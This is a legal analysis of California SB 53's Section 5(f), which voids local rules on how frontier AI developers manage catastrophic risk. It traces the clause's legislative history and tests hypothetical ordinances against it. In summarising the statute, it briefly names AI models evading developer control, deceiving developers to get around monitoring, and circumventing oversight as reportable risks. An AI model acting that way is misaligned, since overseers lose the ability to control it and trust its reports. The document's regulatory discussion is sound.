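# California SB 53's bar on local rules for frontier AI developers

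## What SB 53 requires and how its bar on local rules was added

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 5(f) voids any rule adopted by a city, county or other local agency on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concerns how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

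City attorneys, council members and developers need to know whether this clause, the local bar, covers a given local measure. People who think the act is too weak need to know which governments can still add to it. Both answers start with the act's definitions, because the local bar uses them. The clause's history also matters, because legislators wrote it in the same few weeks of 2025 in which they removed several stricter requirements from the bill.

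### Whom the act covers

The act sorts developers by the computing power used to train their models and then by revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

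A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with no revenue that begins a big enough training run is therefore a frontier developer, but not a large one.

Catastrophic risk has an equally specific meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

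- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover many common worries about AI, such as biased hiring tools, deepfake pornography and job losses, however many people they affect.

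### What developers must do

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). It must also cover models the developer uses only in-house, including the risk that such a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

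The act does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. A developer complies if its framework addresses every required topic, even in modest terms, and it follows that framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), accordingly called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many AI companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

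Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
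- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

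Local governments see little of this information. The act exempts the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from California's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the act does not list cities or counties as recipients. Only the 24-hour notice could go directly to a local agency.

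Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are not violations. Developers also may not silence or punish employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a substantial danger or a breach of the act.

A large frontier developer that breaks the publication, reporting or honesty rules, or departs from its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not city or district attorneys. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but does not face this penalty. The whistleblower provisions separately allow employees to go to court themselves.

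### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. Federal law can displace state law, and state law can displace city and county laws, called ordinances.

Preemption is express when the words of the statute displace the lower law, as in Section 5(f), which begins "This act preempts any rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law". Preemption is implied when a court infers it, either because the two laws conflict or because the higher law covers its whole field. Suppose SB 53 had no Section 5(f) and a city forbade large frontier developers from publishing their frameworks. No developer could obey both laws, so a court would set the ordinance aside even though SB 53 did not mention local rules.

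On one subject, SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules, whether those rules are stricter than the act, milder, or identical to it. This goes further than a ceiling, which would forbid only stricter rules. California's minimum wage, by contrast, is a floor, so cities may require employers to pay more, and many do.

The bar on local rules is an exception in an act that otherwise leaves room for additional disclosures and duties. The act encourages developers to disclose more than it requires, and Section 5(c) makes its duties cumulative with duties under other law. Under Section 5(e), the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

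### From SB 1047 to a unanimous Senate vote

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, including the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would also have required them to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope by regulation and set auditing standards. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence.

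Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so, and that it applied strict standards whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence. The passages of his message that the committee reprinted do not mention cities or counties.

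It is less clear whether SB 1047 barred local rules. Neither the committee's summary of that bill nor the shorter one in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists such a clause. But summaries this short could easily omit one, so they are weak evidence that the idea was new in 2025.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. SB 53's supporters presented the bill as an implementation of the group's final report, published in June 2025. The recommendations that the committee discussed concern transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers, independent evaluation and which developers to cover, and do not include a limit on local power.

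Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a statement of intent to legislate. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a bill page from a nonprofit California newsroom, show that after the February amendments the bill consisted of protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

The bill still had only those two parts on 28 May, when the Senate passed it 37–0, a vote listed in the California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025). It did not yet include the framework, the transparency report, the incident reports or the bar on local rules, so the vote does not show unanimous support for the act that followed.

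### The changes of August and September 2025

Wiener added the transparency duties in the Assembly on 8 July. The 17 July version also required large developers, starting in 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had substantially followed their own safety protocols.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. On 29 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–1, the first time any member had voted against it. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) lists two conditions for SB 53, which were to remove the audit requirement and to raise the revenue threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million. Both changes were in the 2 September text. On 5 September the Assembly amended the bill again, this time throughout, and added the bar on local rules.

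| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | 2 September |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | 2 September |
| Updating who the act covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | 5 September |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | 5 September |
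| Where incident reports go | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | 5 September |
| Assessments of models in internal use | Public summaries | Confidential summaries to the state | 5 September |
| Local rules on catastrophic risk | No provision | Void if adopted since 1 January 2025 | 5 September |

The privacy committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September, lists all of these changes except the new destination for incident reports as ways the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". One entry reads "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models". The fiscal committee had removed the audits a week before the clause on local rules was in print, so the dates do not support reading the two changes as parts of a single bargain struck on 5 September. The list can give that impression because it combines changes made at different times since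 the privacy committee's first hearing in July.

The rewrite of 5 September also made the bill stricter in some ways. The bill had covered only large developers, but the new text created a wider class of frontier developers and gave the smaller ones some duties too. It also replaced a graduated scale of penalties with a single cap of $1 million. Under the old scale, an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it. The new text dropped that grace period. In principle, the $1 million cap now applies even to a minor violation, although the penalty must reflect the violation's severity.

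Legislators took the audit requirement out of the state bill and, within days, barred local governments from imposing it themselves. A city ordinance restoring the audits for developers within its limits would regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which the clause forbids. The two changes make stronger rules harder to adopt, whether or not anyone planned them together. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to widen or narrow the class of large developers by regulation, so a change in scope now needs a new statute.

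The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45–7, according to an early count that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses used before the roll call was available. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29–8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). This was eight days after the local bar first appeared. The tally doesn't include senators' reasons, so the eight who voted no may have objected to any of the new provisions.

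### Who asked for the local bar

The one reason the privacy committee gave for the clause was that it responded to the bill's opponents, which were trade and business associations. The Business Software Alliance, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further.

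The committee printed, with some cuts, a joint letter on the bill's 5 September text from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In the printed text, the groups did not ask for a bar on local rules, complain about local ordinances, or include the subject among the improvements for which they thanked Wiener. They argued that a law on catastrophic risk should be based on the model rather than the size of the company, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. They wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They also worried about trade secrets, saw no need for special whistleblower rules for one industry, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation.

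The Chamber of Progress also did not address local rules in its letter, which the Senate floor analysis reprinted. The group criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that is not in the final bill, so it was evidently working from an older version.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the bill, came closest to arguing for uniform rules. It told the committee that it would rather see frontier safety handled federally than through "a patchwork of state regulations". That comparison did not cover local rules, but the same reasoning would apply to them. California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, and a developer might well prefer one set of duties to the chance of several. Industry groups were also pressing Congress that year to stop states from regulating AI at all. A private request for the clause would not be surprising, but the published papers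 do not record one.

There is no recorded opposition to the clause either. The lists of supporters and opponents in the two analyses include no city, county or association of local governments. This may be due more to a lack of time than to indifference. The new text came out on a Friday, the committee's hearing was the following Thursday, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

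The clause was also easy to miss. The digest at the head of the bill described it accurately, but the privacy committee mentioned it only once, in its opening summary, and left it out of a 34-point account of what the bill did. The floor analysis that senators had for their final vote also omitted it from a list of the bill's nine effects. Wiener's statements in the two documents don't mention it either. None of the sixteen findings that open the act and explain its purposes gives a reason for displacing local law.

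The record therefore does not show who proposed the local bar, and it contains no debate about the bar's merits. A judge deciding how far the clause reaches could tell from the committee's phrase about opposition that legislators meant the clause as a concession, but not which local rules they had in mind.

### Two traps in the legislative papers

The committee's wording is also broader than the law, so it overstates how much power cities lost. "Local regulation of frontier models" would cover any ordinance about the models themselves, including one on how a city's own police department may use a chatbot. Section 5(f) covers only the regulation of frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk".

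The Senate floor analysis contains a different error. It reprints a statement from Wiener's office and a letter from the Secure AI Project and other supporters, both describing a version of the bill from before 5 September. That version let the Attorney General adjust the act's scope by regulation and receive the incident reports. The Legislature had already removed the power to adjust the scope, and the analysis's own summary correctly describes the enacted version, in which the Department of Technology makes recommendations and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports.

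## How to tell whether a local rule is barred

Section 5(f) voids a local measure only if the measure meets five conditions. The official text of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts all of them in one long sentence, which breaks down into these questions:

1. Is the measure a "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law"?
2. Did a "city, county, city and county, municipality, or local agency" adopt it?
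3. Did that body adopt it on or after 1 January 2025?
4. Is it "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers"?
5. Does it concern "their management of catastrophic risk"?

If any answer is no, the bar on local rules does not apply, although a court may still find that the measure conflicts with state law in another way. If all five answers are yes, the measure has no legal effect, even if it would further the act's aims.

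The party alleging preemption has the burden of demonstrating it, as Justice Jenkins wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023). Here, that party is the company challenging the ordinance. Preemption is a question of law, so an appeals court decides it without deferring to the trial judge. Several words in the five questions are unclear, and where the arguments about them are evenly balanced, the burden should favour the city.

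### A formula from privacy law

The lists in the first two questions are standard legislative wording. A California law on website privacy policies from 2004 has nearly the same ones. Its preemption clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22578*, covers "all rules, regulations, codes, ordinances, and other laws" adopted by the same five kinds of local body. The state's spyware law uses the same wording in *Business and Professions Code section 22947.5*.

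The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which gives people rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them, also has a clause barring local rules. That clause, the California Legislature's *Civil Code Section 1798.180* (2023), is the most useful comparison because SB 53 reuses its lists but changes almost everything else.

| | Consumer Privacy Act, section 1798.180 | SB 53, section 5(f) |
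|---|---|---|
| Statewide concern | Declares the subject "a matter of statewide concern" | No declaration |
| Required link between the local law and the subject | "regarding" | "specifically related to" |
| Local laws that were already on the books | Covers them, whatever their age | Covers them only if adopted since 1 January 2025 |
| Location | Civil Code | Outside the codes |

The missing declaration matters mainly to charter cities, whose laws on municipal affairs can prevail over state law. The change from "regarding" to "specifically related to" helps all cities, because the new phrase requires a closer link. Since legislators could have used the broader word from the well-known privacy act, a court may infer that they meant to leave more room for local law. That inference is only moderately strong, because the clause first appeared eight days before the final vote and the drafters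 may not have compared each word with the privacy act.

### A clause outside the codes

California sorts most of its statutes by subject into 29 codes. Chris Micheli (2022) explains in *What Are 'Statutes Other Than Codes?'* that the remaining laws are "uncodified" and that lawyers cite them by year and chapter. Sections 2, 3 and 4 of SB 53 add text to the Business and Professions Code, the Government Code and the Labor Code. Section 5, which contains the local bar, does not add text to any code, so the bar appears only in chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

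Being uncodified does not weaken the provision. A 2014 Court of Appeal footnote, reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, describes an uncodified provision as "fully a part of the statutory law" and cites a 1937 case in support. *Should Legislative Intent Statements Be Codified*, a column in Capitol Weekly, addresses a related question, whether courts give more weight to a statement of legislative intent if it is codified. The columnist knew of no California appellate decision that draws this distinction, but some commentators do, partly because codified statements are easier to find.

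In practice, the main danger is overlooking the clause, because it isn't in the Business and Professions Code with SB 53's definitions, developer duties and penalties. The Consumer Privacy Act's bar is easier to find because it is among the act's other sections.

Section 5's location also makes it unclear which definitions apply. SB 53 defines its terms twice, once in the Business and Professions Code and once in the Labor Code, and each set applies "for purposes of this chapter". Section 5 is in neither chapter. A court would almost certainly borrow the definitions anyway, because "frontier developer" has no settled meaning without them. But the two chapters define catastrophic risk differently, so a few local rules would be valid under one definition and void under the other.

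### Laws, resolutions and "other law"

Section 5(f) lists ordinances, building codes and department regulations by name, and "other law" presumably includes amendments to a city's charter. Resolutions are harder to classify because section 5(f) does not mention them and city councils use them for many purposes, from congratulating a football team to setting fees. A privacy statute from another state, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig quotes, does mention them, displacing any local "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation".

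A city could argue from this that drafters who want to cover resolutions name them, and that "other law" at the end of a list means only things of the same kind as the items before it. A developer would reply that a document's title cannot matter, because a council could otherwise escape the bar by passing its audit requirement as a resolution. The sensible way to reconcile these arguments is to look at the resolution's effect. If it requires a company to do something, or the company pays a penalty or loses a permit for not doing it, the resolution works as a law and the clause should cover it. There is no law to preempt if the company can ignore the resolution without consequences.

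A city that sets terms for its own purchases or files a lawsuit may not be making law, so those cases need separate analysis.

### Which bodies count, and whether voters do

The list includes "city and county," which covers San Francisco. Section 5 does not define "local agency." California statutes often use the term for special districts and school districts, and it would add little to the list if it meant only cities and counties. State departments are not on the list, so the clause does not limit their regulations.

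The difficult case is an ordinance that residents propose by petition and pass at an election, because it is not obvious that the city has "adopted" it. The best authority for saying that it has not is the Supreme Court of California's *California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* (2017). Campaigners in Upland proposed an initiative to allow up to three medical marijuana dispensaries, each paying the city $75,000 a year. City staff estimated that licensing and inspection would cost a little over $15,000 and concluded that the rest was a general tax. The state constitution lets a "local government" impose a general tax only after a vote at a regular general election, so the city refused to hold the earlier special election that the campaigners wanted.

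The court sided with the campaigners, holding that "local government" did not include voters using the initiative, even though the constitution defined the term with a list much like SB 53's, beginning "any county, city, city and county". It also held that courts should presume a provision does not limit the initiative unless the text refers to it directly or there is a similarly clear sign that limiting it was part of the provision's purpose. Section 5(f) does not refer to voters or initiatives, and nothing in the committee papers suggests that legislators thought about them.

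Developers would have two good replies. First, the rule in Upland concerned the timing of an election, and the court drew on earlier cases that had refused to apply procedural limits to voters. Section 5(f) takes a whole subject away from local law, and it would be strange if a city's voters kept a power that the city itself had lost. Second, Justice Leondra Kruger, who disagreed with the majority on this point, reasoned in a passage quoted by the legal news site JD Supra that a tax passed by voters is still a tax of the local government, which collects and spends it. An audit ordinance passed by voters would likewise be enforced by city officials as city law. SCOCAblog's *Opinion Analysis S234148 California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* found the textual arguments on the two sides evenly balanced. The voters' case under SB 53 therefore depends mostly on the presumption in favour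 of initiatives.

State law could still preempt an ordinance passed by voters, even if the wording of section 5(f) does not cover it. In 2016, 56% of voters in Monterey County approved Measure Z, which banned new oil and gas wells and the underground injection of wastewater from drilling. State law required a state supervisor to decide which production methods were suitable, and the measure took away some of those decisions. In an opinion by Jenkins, the court held that state law preempted the measure, applying the same tests it uses for ordinances passed by councils. The court found implied preemption, so the case does not settle what "adopted by a city" means in an express clause such as section 5(f).

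Campaigners also face the risk that a city council will adopt their proposed ordinance itself. Under the election statute that the Supreme Court of California described in 2017, a council that received a petition with enough signatures could do this instead of calling an election. An audit ordinance passed this way would plainly be one that the city had adopted.

### The cut-off date

The bar covers local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, a year before the act took effect. That date is six days before Wiener introduced the bill and eight months before the clause was in print. If a county had adopted a testing rule for frontier developers in March 2025, it could not have known about the bar. Section 5(f) would have voided the rule only from January 2026, when the act took effect. The clause has no provision on whether the county could still collect a fine for a breach in 2025. A rule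 adopted in December 2024 would be outside the clause, however strict it was.

The Consumer Privacy Act handled the same interval differently. Its local bar became operative on 23 September 2018, according to the history note in the California Legislature's *Civil Code Section 1798.180* (2019), but consumers' rights under the act began only on 1 January 2020, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1121* (2018). For more than fifteen months, cities could not regulate the sale of personal data even though the state's own rules had not started. SB 53 left cities free to adopt rules until the state's rules began, then cancelled any they had adopted in the meantime.

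"Adopted" is ambiguous when a council amends an old law. If a city extends a 2024 audit ordinance to more companies in 2026, a developer could argue that the whole amended ordinance is a 2026 law and therefore void. The city would argue that only the extension is new. The city's reading is better, because the council did not readopt the older provisions by leaving them unchanged. If the council repealed the whole ordinance and passed a new version, the city would probably lose the benefit of the earlier date. The bar also covers regulations that a city department issues in 2026 under a 2024 ordinance, because they are new rules.

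No legislative paper explains the choice of date. It may have been aimed at a particular ordinance, or it may just be the start of the year in which the bill was introduced. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named no local measure as a reason for the clause in its hearing analysis or its later floor summary, though a city may still have had such a rule. It would also be hard to tell whether the clause has discouraged anyone from proposing a rule, since a council member who drops an idea on a city attorney's advice may leave no public record.

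### "Specifically related to" frontier developers

This condition is easy to apply at the extremes. An ordinance that uses the term "frontier developer" or copies the threshold of 10^26 operations is specifically about these companies. A fire code applies to their offices but isn't specifically about them. A rule requiring hospitals to test any AI model before using it on patients regulates hospitals, even if most of the models come from frontier developers.

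It is harder to tell whether a local rule is barred when it covers frontier developers and some others. For example, a city might require safety tests from everyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state's threshold. That rule would cover every frontier developer and some smaller companies.

The city would argue that the word "specifically" would be redundant if the clause covered every law that affects frontier developers, and that the Legislature could have written "regarding", as it did in the privacy act. The developer would point to the loose phrase "related to" and argue that, under the city's reading, a city could avoid the clause by including one small start-up in an ordinance written for five large companies.

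Courts consider what a local rule does as well as what it is called. Supporters of Measure Z called it a land-use ordinance, since cities and counties have wide powers over land use. The trial judge called it a "pretextual attempt to do indirectly" what the county could not do directly, and the Supreme Court also declined to treat it as a rule about where drilling could take place. A court would probably examine the 10^25 rule in the same way. The city would have a good case if the rule applied to thirty companies and the city could explain why models of that size were dangerous, but a poor one if the rule covered only five frontier developers and one other company.

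### "Management of catastrophic risk"

SB 53 does not define "management", but a court would very likely apply the word to audits, capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and plans for incidents, which are all topics of the frontier AI framework. A city could argue for a narrower reading, because the act defines the framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If these are three different activities and the local bar covers only the first, a rule requiring developers to assess a model, or to publish the results, would survive. The argument is weak because the act also forbids developers to mislead the public about their "management of catastrophic risk", and it is hard to believe that the legislature meant to exempt lies about mitigation.

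The definition's numerical thresholds give cities more room to regulate, at least in theory. Because the definition requires more than 50 victims or very large property damage, an ordinance about AI accidents that injure ten people falls outside it. But an ordinance on accidents that injure "ten or more" also covers those that injure a hundred, and the bar would apply to at least that part of it. To avoid the bar, the city would have to exempt the worst accidents from its own rule. Even then, a developer could argue that the city was in effect regulating catastrophic risk, because the precautions are largely the same for ten victims as for a hundred.

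The choice between the two definitions also matters here. In the Business and Professions Code, catastrophic risk comes from a developer's frontier models. In the Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers, it comes from any of the developer's foundation models, including smaller ones. Suppose a company that has trained a frontier model also offers a much smaller general-purpose model, and a city requires it to check whether the small model helps people make biological weapons. The city's rule is void under the Labor Code definition but stands under the other, because only the Labor Code definition counts risks from the small model as catastrophic risk.

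The narrower definition seems more likely to be right. The duties to manage catastrophic risk are in the Business and Professions Code, while the Labor Code chapter uses a wide definition to protect employees who report a danger from any model. The committee's phrase about local regulation of "frontier models" also supports the narrower definition. A developer can argue for the broader one because section 5(f) begins with "This act", and the act includes the Labor Code chapter.

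These definitions may change, because the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the Legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer. If legislators lowered the computing threshold, the state's duties would apply to more companies. Local rules on catastrophic risk would probably no longer apply to those companies unless legislators also amended section 5(f).

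### Why Section 5(c) does not rescue a barred rule

Section 5(c) appears to support the opposite conclusion. Under it, the act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and do not relieve anyone of those other duties. Local ordinances are law, and section 5(f) uses the phrase "other law" for local measures. A city might therefore argue that section 5(c) preserves its audit requirement.

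The argument fails because section 5(c) concerns the effect of the act's duties, while section 5(f) concerns whether other laws are valid. Under section 5(c), a developer cannot refuse to obey another law on the ground that it has already published a framework. But once section 5(f) has voided an ordinance, no obligation remains for section 5(c) to preserve. If section 5(c) protected every local duty, section 5(f) would have no effect, and courts avoid such readings. The same reasoning applies to the last words of section 5(c), which protect rights and remedies under "existing law". A county with an ordinance from March 2025 might rely on those words, since its ordinance existed when the act passed, but they too describe only the effect of the act's duties.

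Section 5(c) helps cities where the local bar does not apply. If an ordinance predates 2025 or applies to businesses generally, complying with SB 53 does not excuse a frontier developer from following it.

Both sides could also cite section 5(b), which requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A developer would argue that one purpose was to create a single set of rules for California, which a broad reading of section 5(f) would serve. The finding that best supports this view calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A city would answer that the findings concern transparency and public safety and do not mention uniformity between cities, so a liberal reading should favour additional safeguards. The city's argument is somewhat stronger, but section 5(b) is too general to override clear wording and would matter only in a close case.

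### Six measures put to the test

The table applies the five questions to six hypothetical measures. It omits the third question because the measures all date from 2027, which makes the answer yes for each.

| Measure | A law? | Adopted by a local body? | Specifically about frontier developers? | About catastrophic risk? | Barred by section 5(f)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's supervisors require an outside safety audit before release of a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
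| San Francisco's voters pass the same ordinance by initiative | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| A city requires all businesses to report serious cyber incidents | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| A county sets rules for chatbots used by children | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording | No | No |
| A city requires audits from developers below 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No, as SB 53 defines it | No |
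| A council passes a resolution urging developers to accept audits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The San Francisco audit ordinance is the clearest case of a barred rule. The city could not save it by making the audit cheap or letting developers choose the auditor, because the clause depends on a rule's subject, not on how demanding it is. The city could instead limit the audit to whether a model discriminates by race, which would not concern catastrophic risk. If the ordinance required both kinds of audit, the discrimination part might survive, provided a court could separate it from the rest.

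If the same ordinance goes to the voters, the argument from the Upland case is strongest when residents write the measure and collect the signatures. If supervisors draft it and place it on the ballot, it looks much more like an act of the city, and the presumption that protects citizens' initiatives has less force.

**Cyber incidents.** A city ordinance that requires businesses to report cyber incidents would cover a frontier developer whose model weights are stolen, just as it would cover a bank whose customer records are stolen. The overlap with SB 53's incident reports would not bar the ordinance, because it was not written for frontier developers and section 5(c) makes duties cumulative. Adding a special 12-hour deadline for stolen frontier model weights would be risky. The developer would have the stronger argument against the deadline, even if the city described it as an ordinary measure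 against theft, because protecting weights is one of the topics in the state's required framework.

**Chatbots and children.** Suppose the county worries that chatbots encourage self-harm. SB 53 would not bar an ordinance on this, even one that names frontier developers, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk counts victims in a single incident, and this harm happens to one child at a time. The total number of children affected makes no difference. Other state laws on chatbots might still block the ordinance.

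**Developers below the threshold.** The city has to define this group by company, not by model, because a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer when it releases a smaller one. An audit rule for "models below 10^26 operations" would therefore also apply to the largest developers and raise the problem of the two definitions again. A rule limited to companies that have never begun a frontier training run avoids this.

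Oddly, a city may demand audits from the less advanced developers but not from the most advanced ones, and it loses that power over a company on the day the company starts a large enough training run. Both sides in a dispute about implied preemption could cite the act's findings. In one, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another, it accepts that such companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

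A council can use a resolution to ask developers to hire auditors, praise those that do and invite the others to explain themselves at a public meeting. If the resolution also required the planning department to refuse permits to companies without an audit, it would have legal consequences, and the council would be in the same position as San Francisco's supervisors.

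## Whether a charter city could resist, and what state law would block anyway

If San Francisco passed the audit ordinance and section 5(f) plainly covered it, the city's one remaining defence would be its status as a charter city. Under the California Constitution, some of a charter city's laws override the Legislature's, but this defence would probably fail. It also matters whether other state law would block the ordinance, because if courts would have struck it down without section 5(f), the section took little power from cities.

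### Two grants of local power

Cities and counties get their general lawmaking power from the California Constitution's *Article XI, § 7* (1970), which lets them make "local, police, sanitary, and other ordinances". "Police" has the old legal sense of protecting public health, safety and welfare. A city may act only "within its limits", and its ordinances must not be "in conflict with general laws", which here means state statutes. A conflicting statute always overrides an ordinance that rests on section 7 alone.

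Charter cities have a second grant of power under Article XI, § 5 of the California Constitution. They may make laws "in respect to municipal affairs", and those laws prevail over inconsistent state statutes. On every other subject, a charter city must obey state law as other cities do. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is a charter city and county.

California's constitution doesn't define "municipal affairs". Voters approved the phrase in 1896, and in 1903 a state Supreme Court justice complained of its "loose, indefinable, wild words". The court still decides each dispute on its facts. The California State Treasurer's *Charter City Powers*, part of a guide to public borrowing, calls the concept fluid and says the Legislature can't settle its meaning. SCOCAblog's essay *municipal taxes are almost always municipal affairs* concludes that case-by-case balancing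 will inevitably produce some inconsistent results. Any forecast of how the court would treat a subject as new as frontier AI is therefore uncertain.

### The charter-city test

The modern test comes from a tax dispute. Los Angeles charged most businesses an annual licence tax on gross receipts. In 1979 the Legislature exempted savings banks and similar companies from most local taxes and put them under a single state income tax instead. California Federal, a savings bank with 135 branches across the state, paid the city's tax under protest and sued for a refund.

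The California Supreme Court ruled for the bank in *California Fed. Savings & Loan Assn. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991). The court accepted that local taxation is normally a municipal affair, but held that the total tax burden on a troubled industry had become a statewide concern. It also noted that the city had lost little, since savings banks and other financial corporations had paid about $17 million of its $2.1 billion in revenues for 1985–86.

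The California Supreme Court's *State Bldg. & Constr. Trades Council v. City of Vista* (2012) restated the reasoning as four steps:

1. Does the ordinance regulate something that can count as a municipal affair?
2. Does it actually conflict with state law?
3. Does the state law address a statewide concern?
4. Is the state law reasonably related to that concern, and narrow enough to avoid unnecessary interference in local government?

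A city wins if the answer is yes at both of the first two steps and no at either of the last two. Vista, in San Diego County, won this way. Its voters adopted a charter in 2007 after the city attorney advised that doing so could save millions of dollars, because a charter city might not have to pay the state's "prevailing wage" on public building projects. The city then signed contracts for two fire stations without the wage requirement, and a federation of construction unions sued.

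Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for five of the seven justices, ruled for the city. She treated how a city spends its own money on its own buildings as a core municipal affair. The unions had argued that low pay on city projects would reduce wages across the region, but she found the effect too indirect. She wrote that the state needed "a convincing basis" for interfering, because someone can always find a state interest in even the most local matter.

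### San Francisco's ordinance at each step

The first step would be difficult for San Francisco. The court has recognised taxes, city employees' pay and public works as municipal affairs, all of which concern how a city runs itself. An audit ordinance governs how private companies handle products they sell around the world. San Francisco could argue that it is protecting its own residents, but so is every city that regulates a business, and section 7 already covers such laws without giving them priority over state law. Oakland, also a charter city, conceded in a predatory lending case that regulating mortgage lenders was a statewide concern, and the court called the concession reasonable.

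At the second step, section 5(f) creates the conflict. Without it, a developer could hire an auditor and still publish everything that SB 53 requires. San Francisco might argue that the clause does not apply to charter cities because it doesn't mention them. That argument has some support, since in 1969 the court avoided a conflict with San Jose by finding that the Legislature had not meant the state's wage rules to cover that city's pay scale. But section 5(f) expressly lists a "city and county", and the only one in California is San Francisco, which has a charter.

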